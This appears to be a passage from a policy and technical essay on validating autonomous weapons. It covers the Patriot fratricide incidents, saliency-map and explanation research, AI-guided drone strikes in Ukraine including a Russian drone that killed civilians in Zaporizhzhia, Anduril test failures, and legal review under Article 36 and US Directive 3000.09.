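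Telling the crew what the software had not checked would have been more useful than explaining its classification. If they had been told that no Mode 1 codes were loaded, or how many friendly aircraft had come down the same route that night, they would have known that the lack of a reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. Engineers could provide both facts for a neural network as easily as for a set of rules.

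In the F/A-18 shoot-down, an explanation from the software might have been worse than useless. If interference produced the track, the software could have accurately reported that its data looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion officer instead needed a warning that moving the launchers to "ready" would fire them.

The Army later tried something close to explanations. Hawley reports that it taught trainees to query the system about its classifications, and changed the chain of command to give engagement decisions more oversight. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. This is only weak evidence against querying, because Hawley gives no figures and he considered the training still too short. The underlying problem lasted until at least 2016, when the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, described an upgrade still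 meant to improve identification and reduce false tracks.

Readable rules helped investigators more than they could have helped the crews. The British inquiry could examine the criteria, see that they were too broad for Iraq and say how to narrow them. Reviewers could have done the same before the war, without flight trials. But readable rules were not enough to establish what happened to the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board noted that investigators often lacked the data to determine exact causes. Even with readable rules, investigators need a record of the system's inputs to explain an event.

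### Looking inside a neural network

A neural network has no list of criteria to examine, so researchers have developed ways to produce one after the fact. The most familiar is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that matter most to the model's answer. If S(x) is the model's "tank" score for picture x, the simplest map gives each pixel i the value

|∂S / ∂xᵢ|,

which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. If the bright spots fall on the turret, the model seems to be looking at the tank, and if they fall on the churned mud, the army has found a shortcut.

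In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the learned numbers in trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that described the network's reasoning should have changed beyond recognition. The simple gradient map above and a method called Grad-CAM passed this test. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and a related method hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Some maps also still looked sensible when the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which have no relation to the pictures.

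The failing methods behaved rather like edge detectors, which trace the outlines of objects without identifying them. They would have outlined a tank even if the network had learned almost nothing, yet the outline would probably reassure a weapons reviewer because it looks like a good reason to call the object a tank.

A map that passes the test responds to the model, but people may still be unable to use it to find faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and other colleagues built models known to rely on shortcuts. Several kinds of explanation failed to reveal a shortcut when the user did not already know what to look for, particularly if it was something like a blurred background. Some maps also pointed to shortcuts that the model did not use. A map may therefore help a reviewer who already suspects that a model relies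 on mud, but it may not alert a reviewer who has not thought of mud and needs the help more.

DARPA's Explainable AI programme worked on the wider problem from 2017 to 2021. Its managers' retrospective reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most valuable when the AI was wrong. That is encouraging for weapons, but a Patriot crew with one minute can spare very little effort to interpret an explanation.

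More recently, researchers have tried to trace the computation itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic followed chains of internal features in one of the company's language models, and checked some of them by switching features off and watching how the output changed. They said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same year, a Google DeepMind team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into meaningful features. A much simpler classifier was better at detecting harmful requests.

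Those are language models, and a drone's recogniser is usually a smaller vision model, which might be easier to analyse. But newer vision models have not reliably become easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked people to predict which images would activate individual units in nine networks. None of the modern networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014.

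The most convincing explanations in this field often come from changing the image and measuring the result. The radar experiments did this by blanking out the vehicle or the ground, without looking inside the network. These were performance tests that also helped explain why the network behaved as it did, so performance and interpretability seem less opposed than is usually assumed.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

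An accurate explanation may not improve the user's decision. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) studied people who worked with an AI about as accurate as themselves. The tasks were judging the sentiment of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. People did better with the AI than alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

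Simpler models do not necessarily solve this. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's inner workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A Patriot's rules are readable in the same sense, and a crew member could know them perfectly and still miss that a particular label was absurd.

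Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this with mazes in five studies with 731 participants (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). In hard mazes, which take much longer to solve than to check, people who were shown a drawn route as an explanation followed the AI's wrong answers less often. The benefit shrank when the explanation was itself difficult to follow.

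None of these tasks involved weapons, and a soldier facing a missile may behave differently from a paid volunteer with a maze. Still, the results suggest a test for weapons developers, who could give crews wrong labels with and without the explanation, under a realistic time limit, and count how many the crews catch. If the explanation doesn't raise that number, it should not count as a safeguard, even if the crews like it. When a weapon fires with nobody watching, an explanation cannot be a safeguard at the moment of firing, and is useful only to the people who approve the weapon or investigate it.

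### Performance or reasons

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want international standards to rank real-world performance above interpretability, which they consider poorly standardised for complex models. They would set benchmarks for behaviour, thresholds for performance under changed conditions and rules for recording failures, and leave developers free to choose the type of model. They do take opacity seriously and list it among the main risks of these weapons. Their point is that a validator can measure whether a drone attacks tractors, whereas nobody has an agreed measure of whether its reasons are clear enough. (Governments have a similar difficulty with the word "explainable" in the UN text.)

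The Patriot shoot-downs support, up to a point, the view that a weapon's reliability matters more than whether its workings can be explained. The army that owned the Patriot could inspect its rules, but the system still killed three allied airmen. An opaque classifier with a much lower false-alarm rate would have been a better weapon, despite being harder to interpret.

Colijn and Podar argue nearly the opposite, that regulators should control the classification algorithm and not just the system's results, because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". This is their best argument, and the British inquiry illustrates it. Either nobody had thought to test whether a landing Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, or the result did not reach the battery. Someone who read the criteria with Iraq in mind could have spotted the danger without imagining that particular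 aircraft.

Reading a weapon's rules is especially valuable where testing provides the least evidence. When hostile tracks are rare, the false-alarm rate has to be so low that an army may need hundreds of thousands of trials to confirm it. Engineers who know why a weapon reacts as it does can predict its behaviour in cases that nobody has tested. For example, they know what triggers the Harpy's receiver, so an army does not have to test it against every possible signal.

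That advantage depends on the reason being true, and nobody can yet guarantee this for neural networks. A false but plausible explanation is worse than none, because a validator who believes it may skip the trials that would have exposed the fault. On present evidence, Simmons-Edler and colleagues have the better rule for deciding whether to field a weapon: an explanation should not make up for a poor test result or replace a missing one. But an explanation can reasonably count against a weapon. If a map suggests that the drone relies on mud, the army should blank out the mud, run the trials again and delay approval if the score falls sharply.

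Investigators have the strongest claim to an explanation, but much of what they need is ordinary records. Those who investigated the Patriot shoot-downs needed to know what the radar had received, which codes the crew had loaded and which mode the launchers were in. For the drone, the equivalent would be the image, the exact version of the model, its scores and the limits in force. Engineers could then run the same model on the same image, removing one feature at a time to see which ones change its output.

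## Machine-vision drones in Ukraine

Ukraine and Russia launch thousands of drones at each other every day. Pilots still flew most of them in June 2026, according to a Reuters interview in Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026), but software takes over for part of the attack on a growing number. The war is therefore the best available case for studying how combat affects generalisation, robustness and interpretability. However, the evidence is poor because most of it comes from the two armies and their suppliers.

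### Who chooses the target

These drones use machine vision for two different tasks. In final-approach guidance, which crews call target lock, a person picks the target on a screen and the software keeps the drone on course for it, even if the radio link fails. In autonomous target selection, people send the drone to an area and the software picks what to attack there. Only autonomous target selection makes a drone a LAWS under the GGE's characterisation, which excludes attacks on a specific target that people have already determined.

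Target lock is common. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls it very useful because crews often lose the signal before impact. He also says that every system now on the battlefield largely keeps a human in the loop, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report.

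Official descriptions do not always make clear whether a drone recognises a target unaided or only tracks one that an operator has marked. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the LITAVR drone "identifies the target" and guides itself until impact, which could mean either. Ukraine also has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainians often call any unmanned system "autonomous", according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Even recognition software may leave the choice of target to a person. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, Bondar describes it as a tool that helps operators recognise objects and lock on to them.

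Some attacks are hard to classify. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones by lorry to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. It said some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target. People had chosen the bases, but this account doesn't make clear whether a person or the software chose each aircraft.

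### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a filling station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that nobody had been steering it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, they believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the filling station, where its software was to choose the final target, probably propane tanks.

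The drones that investigators recovered around Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six that attacked on 6 July was transmitting. This alone is weak evidence of autonomous targeting, because a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code on the onboard computer is better evidence. The Russians had not encrypted it, and Ukrainian experts who read it said it showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed that the computer in the newspaper's photographs was its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The company said it does not sell the part in Russia but cannot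 control resellers.

All this makes it likely that Russia was testing autonomous target selection around Zaporizhzhia. It is less certain what this particular drone's software did, and nobody has shown publicly whether it had selected anything before the drone hit the wall. The people who examined the code belong to one side of the war, and the reporters saw two other drones, which had failed to explode. Bondar called the strike the first documented case of such a Russian system killing civilians, "if the findings are confirmed", a condition that Rzeczpospolita includes and The Insider leaves out.

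Even if the findings are right, a state could dispute whether the drone was a LAWS. It could argue that people had determined the specific target, the filling station, and the software chose only which part to hit. The exception in the GGE's text does not obviously rule out this argument.

Ukrainian specialists cited in La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA* say Russia began test flights with the mass-produced Molniya drone in May, after trying automatic target selection on another model, the V2U. Air-defence officials in Zaporizhzhia say the test targets included fuel pumps, propane tanks and army recruitment centres. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukraine also intercepted a third autonomous model in the Sumy region.

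### Ukraine's own trials

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that his forces had spent several months testing a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said that no civilians had been harmed, which may be true, but Ukraine has few ways to check behind Russian lines, and Fedorov was describing his own government's weapon.

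HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* relays an account of an earlier test that Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian manufacturer, gave to New Scientist. About two years before he spoke, a unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten drones with no radio link and no video. After about ten minutes, the drones switched to a mode in which a model searched for targets and attacked them. "Whatever it sees will be killed," he said. The unit then sent piloted drones to check the result and found, among other things, a couple of dead soldiers and a lorry. Nobody had recorded the attacks, so the unit inferred that the autonomous drones had caused the deaths.

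Kokhanovskyi supplied the technology but did not supervise the test, and he said the test was never repeated on a wider scale. Other sources at the same event said Ukraine's government forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. Target lock is in wide use, so the rule presumably concerns the decision to attack instead. Kokhanovskyi said the government is discussing with industry whether to relax the rule.

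### Hit rates with and without machine vision

CSIS reports that AI-enabled navigation raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. A large improvement is plausible because a drone that can finish its attack without a signal is less vulnerable to jamming and pilot error.

The study's figures are not very consistent. According to the study, success also becomes three to four times more likely, but its two ranges allow anything from 3.5 times (20% to 70%) to eight times (10% to 80%). One or two drones can reportedly now do the work of eight or nine. If each drone succeeds with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones on average for one success, so needing eight or nine drones implies an old success rate of about 12%, whereas "three to four times" implies one near 20%. The figures look like rounded estimates from several people rather than totals from one count.

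CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The manufacturers want to sell these drones, and the officials had already decided to buy more. The study's summary gives the rates but not the number of flights they are based on. It also notes that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

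A single success rate can also leave out most of what a validator needs to know. In a hypothetical set of 100 launches, 20 drones crash or turn back and 80 complete an attack. Of those 80, 60 hit something, but six of them hit the wrong object.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per completed attack | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Hits on the right target per launch | 54 / 100 | 54% |
| Wrong objects among the hits | 6 / 60 | 10% |

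A manufacturer could advertise any of these as the drone's accuracy, and the first makes the drone look best. None of them includes the enemy vehicles that a drone flew past without detecting.

The comparison also assumes that both kinds of drone had equally difficult missions. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in all, so commanders had to decide who got the scarce ones. Imagine two types that are equally good: both succeed 80% of the time under light jamming and 10% of the time under heavy jamming. If nine in ten of the new drones but only one in ten of the old ones go where jamming is light, their success rates will be

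0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73% and 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%.

Both figures fall inside the reported ranges, even though the new drone in this example is no better than the old one. Nothing suggests that commanders divided the drones so unevenly. They may instead have saved the new drones for the worst jamming, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit. Machine vision probably helps a good deal, but these figures cannot show how much.

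For LAWS, the biggest limitation is that a person had already chosen the target in most of these attacks. A success rate of 75% measures how reliably the drone reaches an object that a person selected, but not whether the same drone, searching alone, would choose a tank rather than a tractor.

### When the operator disappears

Jamming can block a drone's command link, video feed and satellite positioning. It does not affect the image from the drone's own camera, so the recogniser is as accurate as before, but a pilot can no longer correct its errors. Suppose the recogniser marks the wrong object in 5% of attacks and a pilot with a working link catches four-fifths of those errors. Losing the link then raises the share of attacks that end on the wrong object from 1% to 5%, but an army that tested the drone with a working link would have measured 1%.

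Jamming worsens interpretability, because nobody sees the image or the model's score in time to question them. It also worsens generalisation, because a drone that does not know where it is cannot keep to the area for which its army validated it. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself, makes an error on the way and ends up threatening friendly forces or civilians. Over that distance, an uncorrected heading error of one degree puts the drone about 3.5 kilometres off course, which could easily place it over a village instead of a depot.

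The same expert doubts that operators will disappear soon, but jamming gives armies a strong reason to do without them. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop but that people could eventually slow faster systems.

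### Weather, smoke and damaged cameras

Smoke, rain and camera damage affect the image. They worsen generalisation when they produce images unlike the training data, and they test robustness even when the training data includes examples of these conditions. CSIS reports that sensors malfunction in harsh weather and that software struggles to track fast or camouflaged targets. It also says drones can recognise targets from up to 2 kilometres away in optimal conditions, but from only about 1 kilometre on average in combat. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise a range about twice the average in combat.

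In war, these conditions also combine. Five kinds of terrain, four of weather, three densities of smoke and three camera states make 180 combinations. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate in one combination is below 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, so all 180 would take 54,000. In practice, an army would test a few combinations and assume that the others resemble them.

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, thought that the Zaporizhzhia system had been trained in virtual reality. If so, it had to recognise real objects after learning from simulated ones, with the problems that synthetic training images cause. Nobody has shown that such training contributed to the crash into the wall.

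### An enemy who adapts, and software that changes

CSIS says that opponents can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that copying its software takes much longer if it is well encrypted. Encryption also makes a captured model less useful for designing disguises. The Russian drones that came down largely intact in Zaporizhzhia had no encryption. This kind of adaptation by opponents mainly worsens the problem of robustness.

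According to the study, recognition software can identify decoys and camouflaged targets that deceive the human eye, but it needs continuous battlefield data to stay accurate as the enemy's deception improves. Ukrainian companies therefore prefer small models trained on small sets of images, because these are quick to retrain.

This is sensible engineering, but it makes validation much harder. Say an army releases a new version every three weeks and records the outcome of 50 flights a day. Each version completes 1,050 flights, and if none fails, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. Getting the bound down to 0.1% would take 3,000 flights, or 60 days, by which time the version is two updates old. The army can pool flights from several versions only by assuming that they behave alike, and it retrained the model precisely so that it would behave differently. (National rules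 on re-testing decide how far an army may rely on that assumption.)

Frequent retraining can also make generalisation worse. A small model retrained on last month's images from one part of the front may cope better with the enemy's latest disguise but lose its earlier ability to recognise vehicles or work in seasons missing from those images. The army may find out only when the old conditions return.

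### Civilians near the target

A drone is more likely to kill a civilian through a generalisation error when more civilians are nearby. Suppose it wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it sees, wherever it flies, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it attacks at least one is about 5% if it passes five on a track near the front, and about 87% if it passes 200 on its way through a town.

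Whether a strike counts as a good result also depends on whether civilians are nearby. A strike that lands within a "reasonable radius" of a gun may do what the army wanted in an empty field, but in a city the same miss can kill people in the next building. If an army counts both as successes, its success rate hides the harm to civilians, which is the difference that matters most under IHL.

The strike in Zaporizhzhia shows the limits of improving the recogniser. If the investigators are right, the drone was searching for propane tanks at a filling station that civilians were using. With perfect recognition and a clear flight path, it would have reached the tanks, and the results might well have been worse. The most important decision was made by the people who chose the filling station, and testing the software would not have revealed a problem with that choice.

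### Attacks that nobody sees

When a drone has no radio link and destroys its recorder on impact, its army gets no images from it. This damages interpretability most, because engineers have nothing from which to reconstruct the model's choice. It also hides other failures, since there is no record of a tank that the drone missed.

Kokhanovskyi names targets for only about three of the ten drones. The others may have hit something that the piloted drones did not find, crashed, or attacked something that nobody wanted to report. Even if all ten had struck Russian soldiers, the upper bound on the rate of wrong attacks would still be about 26%.

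Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, but those drones may not be typical. If one fault can both disrupt the software and disable the warhead, the wreckage will overrepresent drones with disrupted software. A side that recovers only its enemy's wreckage also learns more about the enemy's model than about its own.

### The Anduril failures

Western manufacturers have had failures too, most publicly Anduril, an American start-up. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the company's Altius drone had crashed twice that month in US Air Force tests. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, one of the drones fell from about 2.4 kilometres over Eglin air base in Florida, and a Ghost X, a small unmanned helicopter, crashed during army training in Germany in January. The Defense Post reports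 that Anduril attributed the Ghost X crash to a rotor problem.

In another failure, in May, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice command software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported the incident, as did The Daily Upside's later *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Stopping may have been the safe response in an exercise, but in a battle it could leave the boats motionless in front of an enemy.

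Soldiers in Ukraine complained that Anduril's earlier Ghost drone struggled against Russian jamming, and the company released the Ghost X in late 2023 to fix this. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has said that its Altius drones destroyed "hundreds of millions of dollars" of Russian equipment, but The Defense Post reports that former staff, officials and operators described a less impressive record. Public reports also disagree on how many Altius drones went to Ukraine. According to OODA Loop's *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, Anduril said it sent hundreds, while Defence Industry Europe counts around 100 among several hundred drones of all kinds. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing secrecy laws.

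Anduril replied that such failures are "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process", according to a report carried by LexisNexis. This is a reasonable answer for the crashes in Florida and Germany, since tests are meant to find faults. It is harder to accept for a drone already in a war, or for one that the company calls battle-ready. The failures do not seem to have troubled the Pentagon, which announced the purchase of up to $50 million worth of Altius drones on the day of one of the Altius demonstrations.

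These reports concern rotors, navigation and command software, all of which a validator has to check as well as target recognition. They provide hardly any evidence about target recognition itself, because none describes a drone that mistook one object for another. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the failures as a hazard because the reports mentioned no harm. The reports also do not show that Anduril's products are worse than its competitors', which may fail as often but get less attention from reporters.

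### Is combat the best test?

CSIS's *Drones and AI on the Ukrainian Battlefield* describes Ukraine as "sort of a laboratory" for future warfare. Tsvok said of the country, "This is the place where you can understand whether your system works." Foreign companies seem to agree, and some have sent their systems there. Ukraine has also set up Brave1 Dataroom, a project that lets allied countries train their software on its battlefield data.

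Combat tests a drone against a real enemy, whereas an exercise has to imitate one. The enemy uses real jamming and has every reason to find the drone's weaknesses. Anduril, for example, redesigned its Ghost drone because it had trouble with Russian jamming. Combat is also the most representative test for next week's fighting on the same front, and an army that ignored its results would be negligent.

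A laboratory experiment has controlled conditions and recorded results, whereas the CSIS figures had no fair comparison group and Kokhanovskyi's test had no recording of the attacks. An army could improve on this for fairly little money. For targets that people have already chosen, it could randomly assign drones with machine vision to some missions and drones without it to others, then include every launch in the results. Commanders would dislike leaving this to chance, but after a few hundred missions they would know how much the software helped.

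Civilians also live where these weapons are being tested. Soldiers are lawful targets whether a person or a model aims the weapon, so the objection is strongest where civilians are present and the software chooses the target. If the investigators are right, the customers at the filling station in Zaporizhzhia were subjected to a trial of a new weapon without their consent. A drug company that tested a product this way would be committing a crime. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that a government might seek out a war to test its weapons. That would be worse still, because the government would be choosing to expose people to the trial.

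Results from Ukraine may also be a poor guide to other wars. Repeated tuning in one setting can make a model brittle elsewhere, and the models used at the front in Ukraine have probably been tuned more than most. Both armies there use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles. An army using the software in a desert or on a tropical coast, against different equipment, would still need to run its own trials, however well the software had performed in Ukraine.

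Developers could learn much of what they need to know about target selection in combat without letting the software attack anything. The software could log what it would have attacked while pilots fly the missions, as it could on unarmed flights in peacetime. Comparing its choices with the pilots' would also cover conditions that peacetime flights cannot, such as the enemy's real camouflage. The main gap would be flights in which jamming cuts the video. Those recordings would stop just when an autonomous drone would have to start choosing targets itself, unless the drone stored them on board and somebody recovered it.

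## National approval: legal reviews and the US directive on autonomous weapons

Someone in government has to decide whether a weapon's trial results are good enough for an army to use it. In a weapons review, lawyers determine whether international law permits the weapon. A government can add a policy check, in which senior officials decide whether to develop and field the weapon. The United States has had such a check for autonomous weapons since 2012, under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

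### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party, but its own policy and military regulations also require legal reviews, as Callahan notes in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (2025).

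The article does not specify who conducts the review or what evidence they need. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes national procedures with no agreed standards or international oversight. Some states include engineers on a review committee, while others consult the weapon's designers or independent specialists. Each state also has to set its own standard of compliance, according to the Lieber Institute's *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021), and that standard is likely to be higher for a crowded city than for a remote, uninhabited area. Two states could therefore both meet their duty while reaching opposite conclusions about the same drone from the same test results.

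Outsiders can rarely compare the two conclusions, because reviews are internal and a published list of a drone's weaknesses would help an enemy.

A country that imports a drone usually knows less about it than the country that built it. Some governments think the manufacturer's or exporter's documents are enough for a review. The ICRC recommends independent evidence, such as tests by the state itself or by a third party it trusts, but these may cost more than a small defence ministry can afford. Foreign documents are a weaker substitute for such tests when the weapon relies on a learned model than when it is an artillery shell, which explodes in much the same way in Norway and in Kenya. A model that recognises vehicles in one country may fail to recognise them in the other.

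### The weapon or its use

States disagree about whether a reviewer should consider the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Boulanin and colleagues associate the United States with the view that nearly any weapon can be used lawfully or unlawfully, and that the responsibility lies with the user. They associate the Netherlands with the view that a reviewer who doubts that the armed forces can use a weapon within those rules should reject it or limit its use.

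The first view makes sense for a rifle but is much less convincing for the drone that looks for tanks. A soldier who fires a rifle chooses the target, whereas the drone's software distinguishes tanks from tractors. A reviewer who leaves distinction to the commander is therefore relying on someone who will never see the vehicle. Boulanin and colleagues also recommend that reviewers consider these rules, since the design settles part of the legal assessment long before an attack.

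Review practitioners report that conditional approvals, known as "yellow-lighted" reviews, are becoming more common. Such approvals are sensible because a validation result holds only within an operating envelope, but commanders need the conditions in a form they can apply. Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, though an adviser in the field may have no time to consult an engineer. A condition such as "daylight only" is easy to apply, while "only where tractors are rare" requires a survey of the district.

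### Verifying a target

Under Article 57 of the same protocol, anyone who plans or orders an attack must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four steps. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the object is a lawful target, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one assessed.

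Sari points out that the duty to verify concerns a specific object. Even if rocket launchers are indisputably military objectives, this does not establish whether the vehicle in front of the camera is a rocket launcher or a lorry. When a weapon finds its own targets, the commander cannot complete the verification at launch because there is no specific vehicle to verify yet, so the weapon has to complete it.

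How difficult that is depends on what the weapon detects. The Harpy detects the signal of a hostile air-defence radar, the feature that puts an object in its target category. Sari compares it with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that recognises objects in images. Its operators normally assign it a target, but he imagines them sending it to search an area for artillery and air-defence vehicles. It would then rely on learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, and its reliability would depend on how closely the two match. The drone that recognises tanks by the mud around them is an extreme example of a poor match.

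The ICRC maintains that people must make the legal determinations, and must do so before activating an autonomous weapon. It therefore wants limits on targets, area and duration that would make an advance judgement realistic. Sari replies that nobody can assess a specific object before the weapon has found it, so requiring a person to make every legal determination would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. He concludes that Article 57 allows a machine to carry out any of the four steps if it meets the required standard. However, the duty to do "everything" feasible generally requires the attacker to involve people where they could do better.

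Boulanin and colleagues expect this disagreement to change how reviewers work. Reviewers have to test whether the machine applies the law correctly if it is allowed to do so, or examine whether its characteristics help or hinder the user if only people may apply the law. The two reviews would need much of the same evidence. The ICRC's commander has to foresee what the drone will hit, so he needs to know how often the objects it marks as tanks really are tanks in the district where he plans to use it.

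Proportionality creates a further difficulty, because no one can weigh the expected harm to civilians before knowing the target and its surroundings. Sari sees three options once the weapon has chosen a target. It can send its data to a person, which slows the attack and requires a working radio link. It can make the judgement itself, which current AI cannot do well. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects that civilians might be harmed. The third option is the most practical, though it would rule out many attacks. Validators would also have to test a second recogniser, which detects civilians and is dangerous when it misses them.

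### How sure is sure enough?

States describe the required certainty in words, and Sari's survey shows how much their wording differs. Britain's manual requires forces to treat a possible civilian as a civilian only where there is "substantial doubt". Under Norway's manual, the target must be more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake and that the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the risk of an error.

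None of these standards refers to a classifier's test score. They concern the probability that a particular object is a lawful target, which also depends on what else is in the area. The formula for the Patriot's "hostile" labels applies here too. If s is the share of tanks that the drone recognises, f the share of tractors that it wrongly marks as tanks, and t the certainty required, the share of vehicles that are tanks has to be at least

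f × t / (f × t + s × (1 − t)).

The drone in the army's contract recognises 98% of tanks and mislabels 2% of tractors as tanks. More than half of the vehicles it marks as tanks will be tanks only if tanks make up more than 2% of the vehicles in the district. In the farming district with forty tractors for every tank, the figure is about 55%. If "reasonable certainty" meant 95%, a figure that no state has set, tanks would have to make up at least 28% of the vehicles. The same drone could therefore satisfy Norway's wording and fall far short of France's, and a lawyer who receives only the 98% figure cannot apply either standard.

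Even in Norway, 55% might not be enough. The duty to do everything feasible would probably have required the army to send a person to look, if it could have done so.

Sari suggests that software can respect the legal presumption in cases of doubt by holding fire whenever its confidence is below a set threshold. This works only if the confidence is accurate. The US Air Force's experimental program reported 90% confidence when it was right about a quarter of the time, so it would have passed almost any threshold a lawyer might have set. The reviewer needs to see how closely the software's confidence matched its accuracy in conditions like those where the army will use the weapon.

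### What a lawyer needs from an engineer

Callahan would ask whether users can prove that a particular system performs its task lawfully in a particular context, rather than whether an AI can be trustworthy. This is a better question because engineers can help answer it, but it also makes lawyers dependent on which tests the engineers choose.

Boulanin and colleagues asked review practitioners whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time could pass a legal review, and the practitioners said it depends on the case. The figure is ambiguous because it could describe a drone that overlooks 5% of tanks, which may make it less useful without breaking any law, or one that attacks 5% of tractors and kills farmers. Engineers should report the two error rates separately for each kind of place.

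Some experts would compare the weapon with a human soldier, though no public record shows how often soldiers misidentify vehicles. Others think a machine should have to do better than a soldier.

Callahan also describes a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He wants developers to test a system on thousands of such ambiguous scenes until it can tell lawful targets from civilian vehicles with extremely high confidence. (He works for Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models.) If the trucks really are identical, testing cannot achieve this from pictures of the trucks alone. The tests would still show that the system cannot tell them apart. The reviewer could then require the system not to fire on pickups, or limit it to targets that do not resemble civilian vehicles.

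Any review will lack some relevant evidence. Experts told Boulanin and colleagues that a reviewer may lack information because nobody could have predicted it, such as an enemy's behaviour, or because nobody knew it mattered.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons. It replaced the 2012 original in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to control each attack, though people commonly misread it that way.

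Its testing requirements address all three technical problems, though each of them leaves a good deal to the testers.

| Problem | What the directive requires | What testers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The weapon works as anticipated in realistic operational environments | Which environments, and how many trials in each |
| Robustness | It does so against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" | How capable the mock enemy should be, and whether it has a copy of the model |
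| Interpretability | Trained operators can readily understand the interface | Whether anyone has to understand why the model chose a target |
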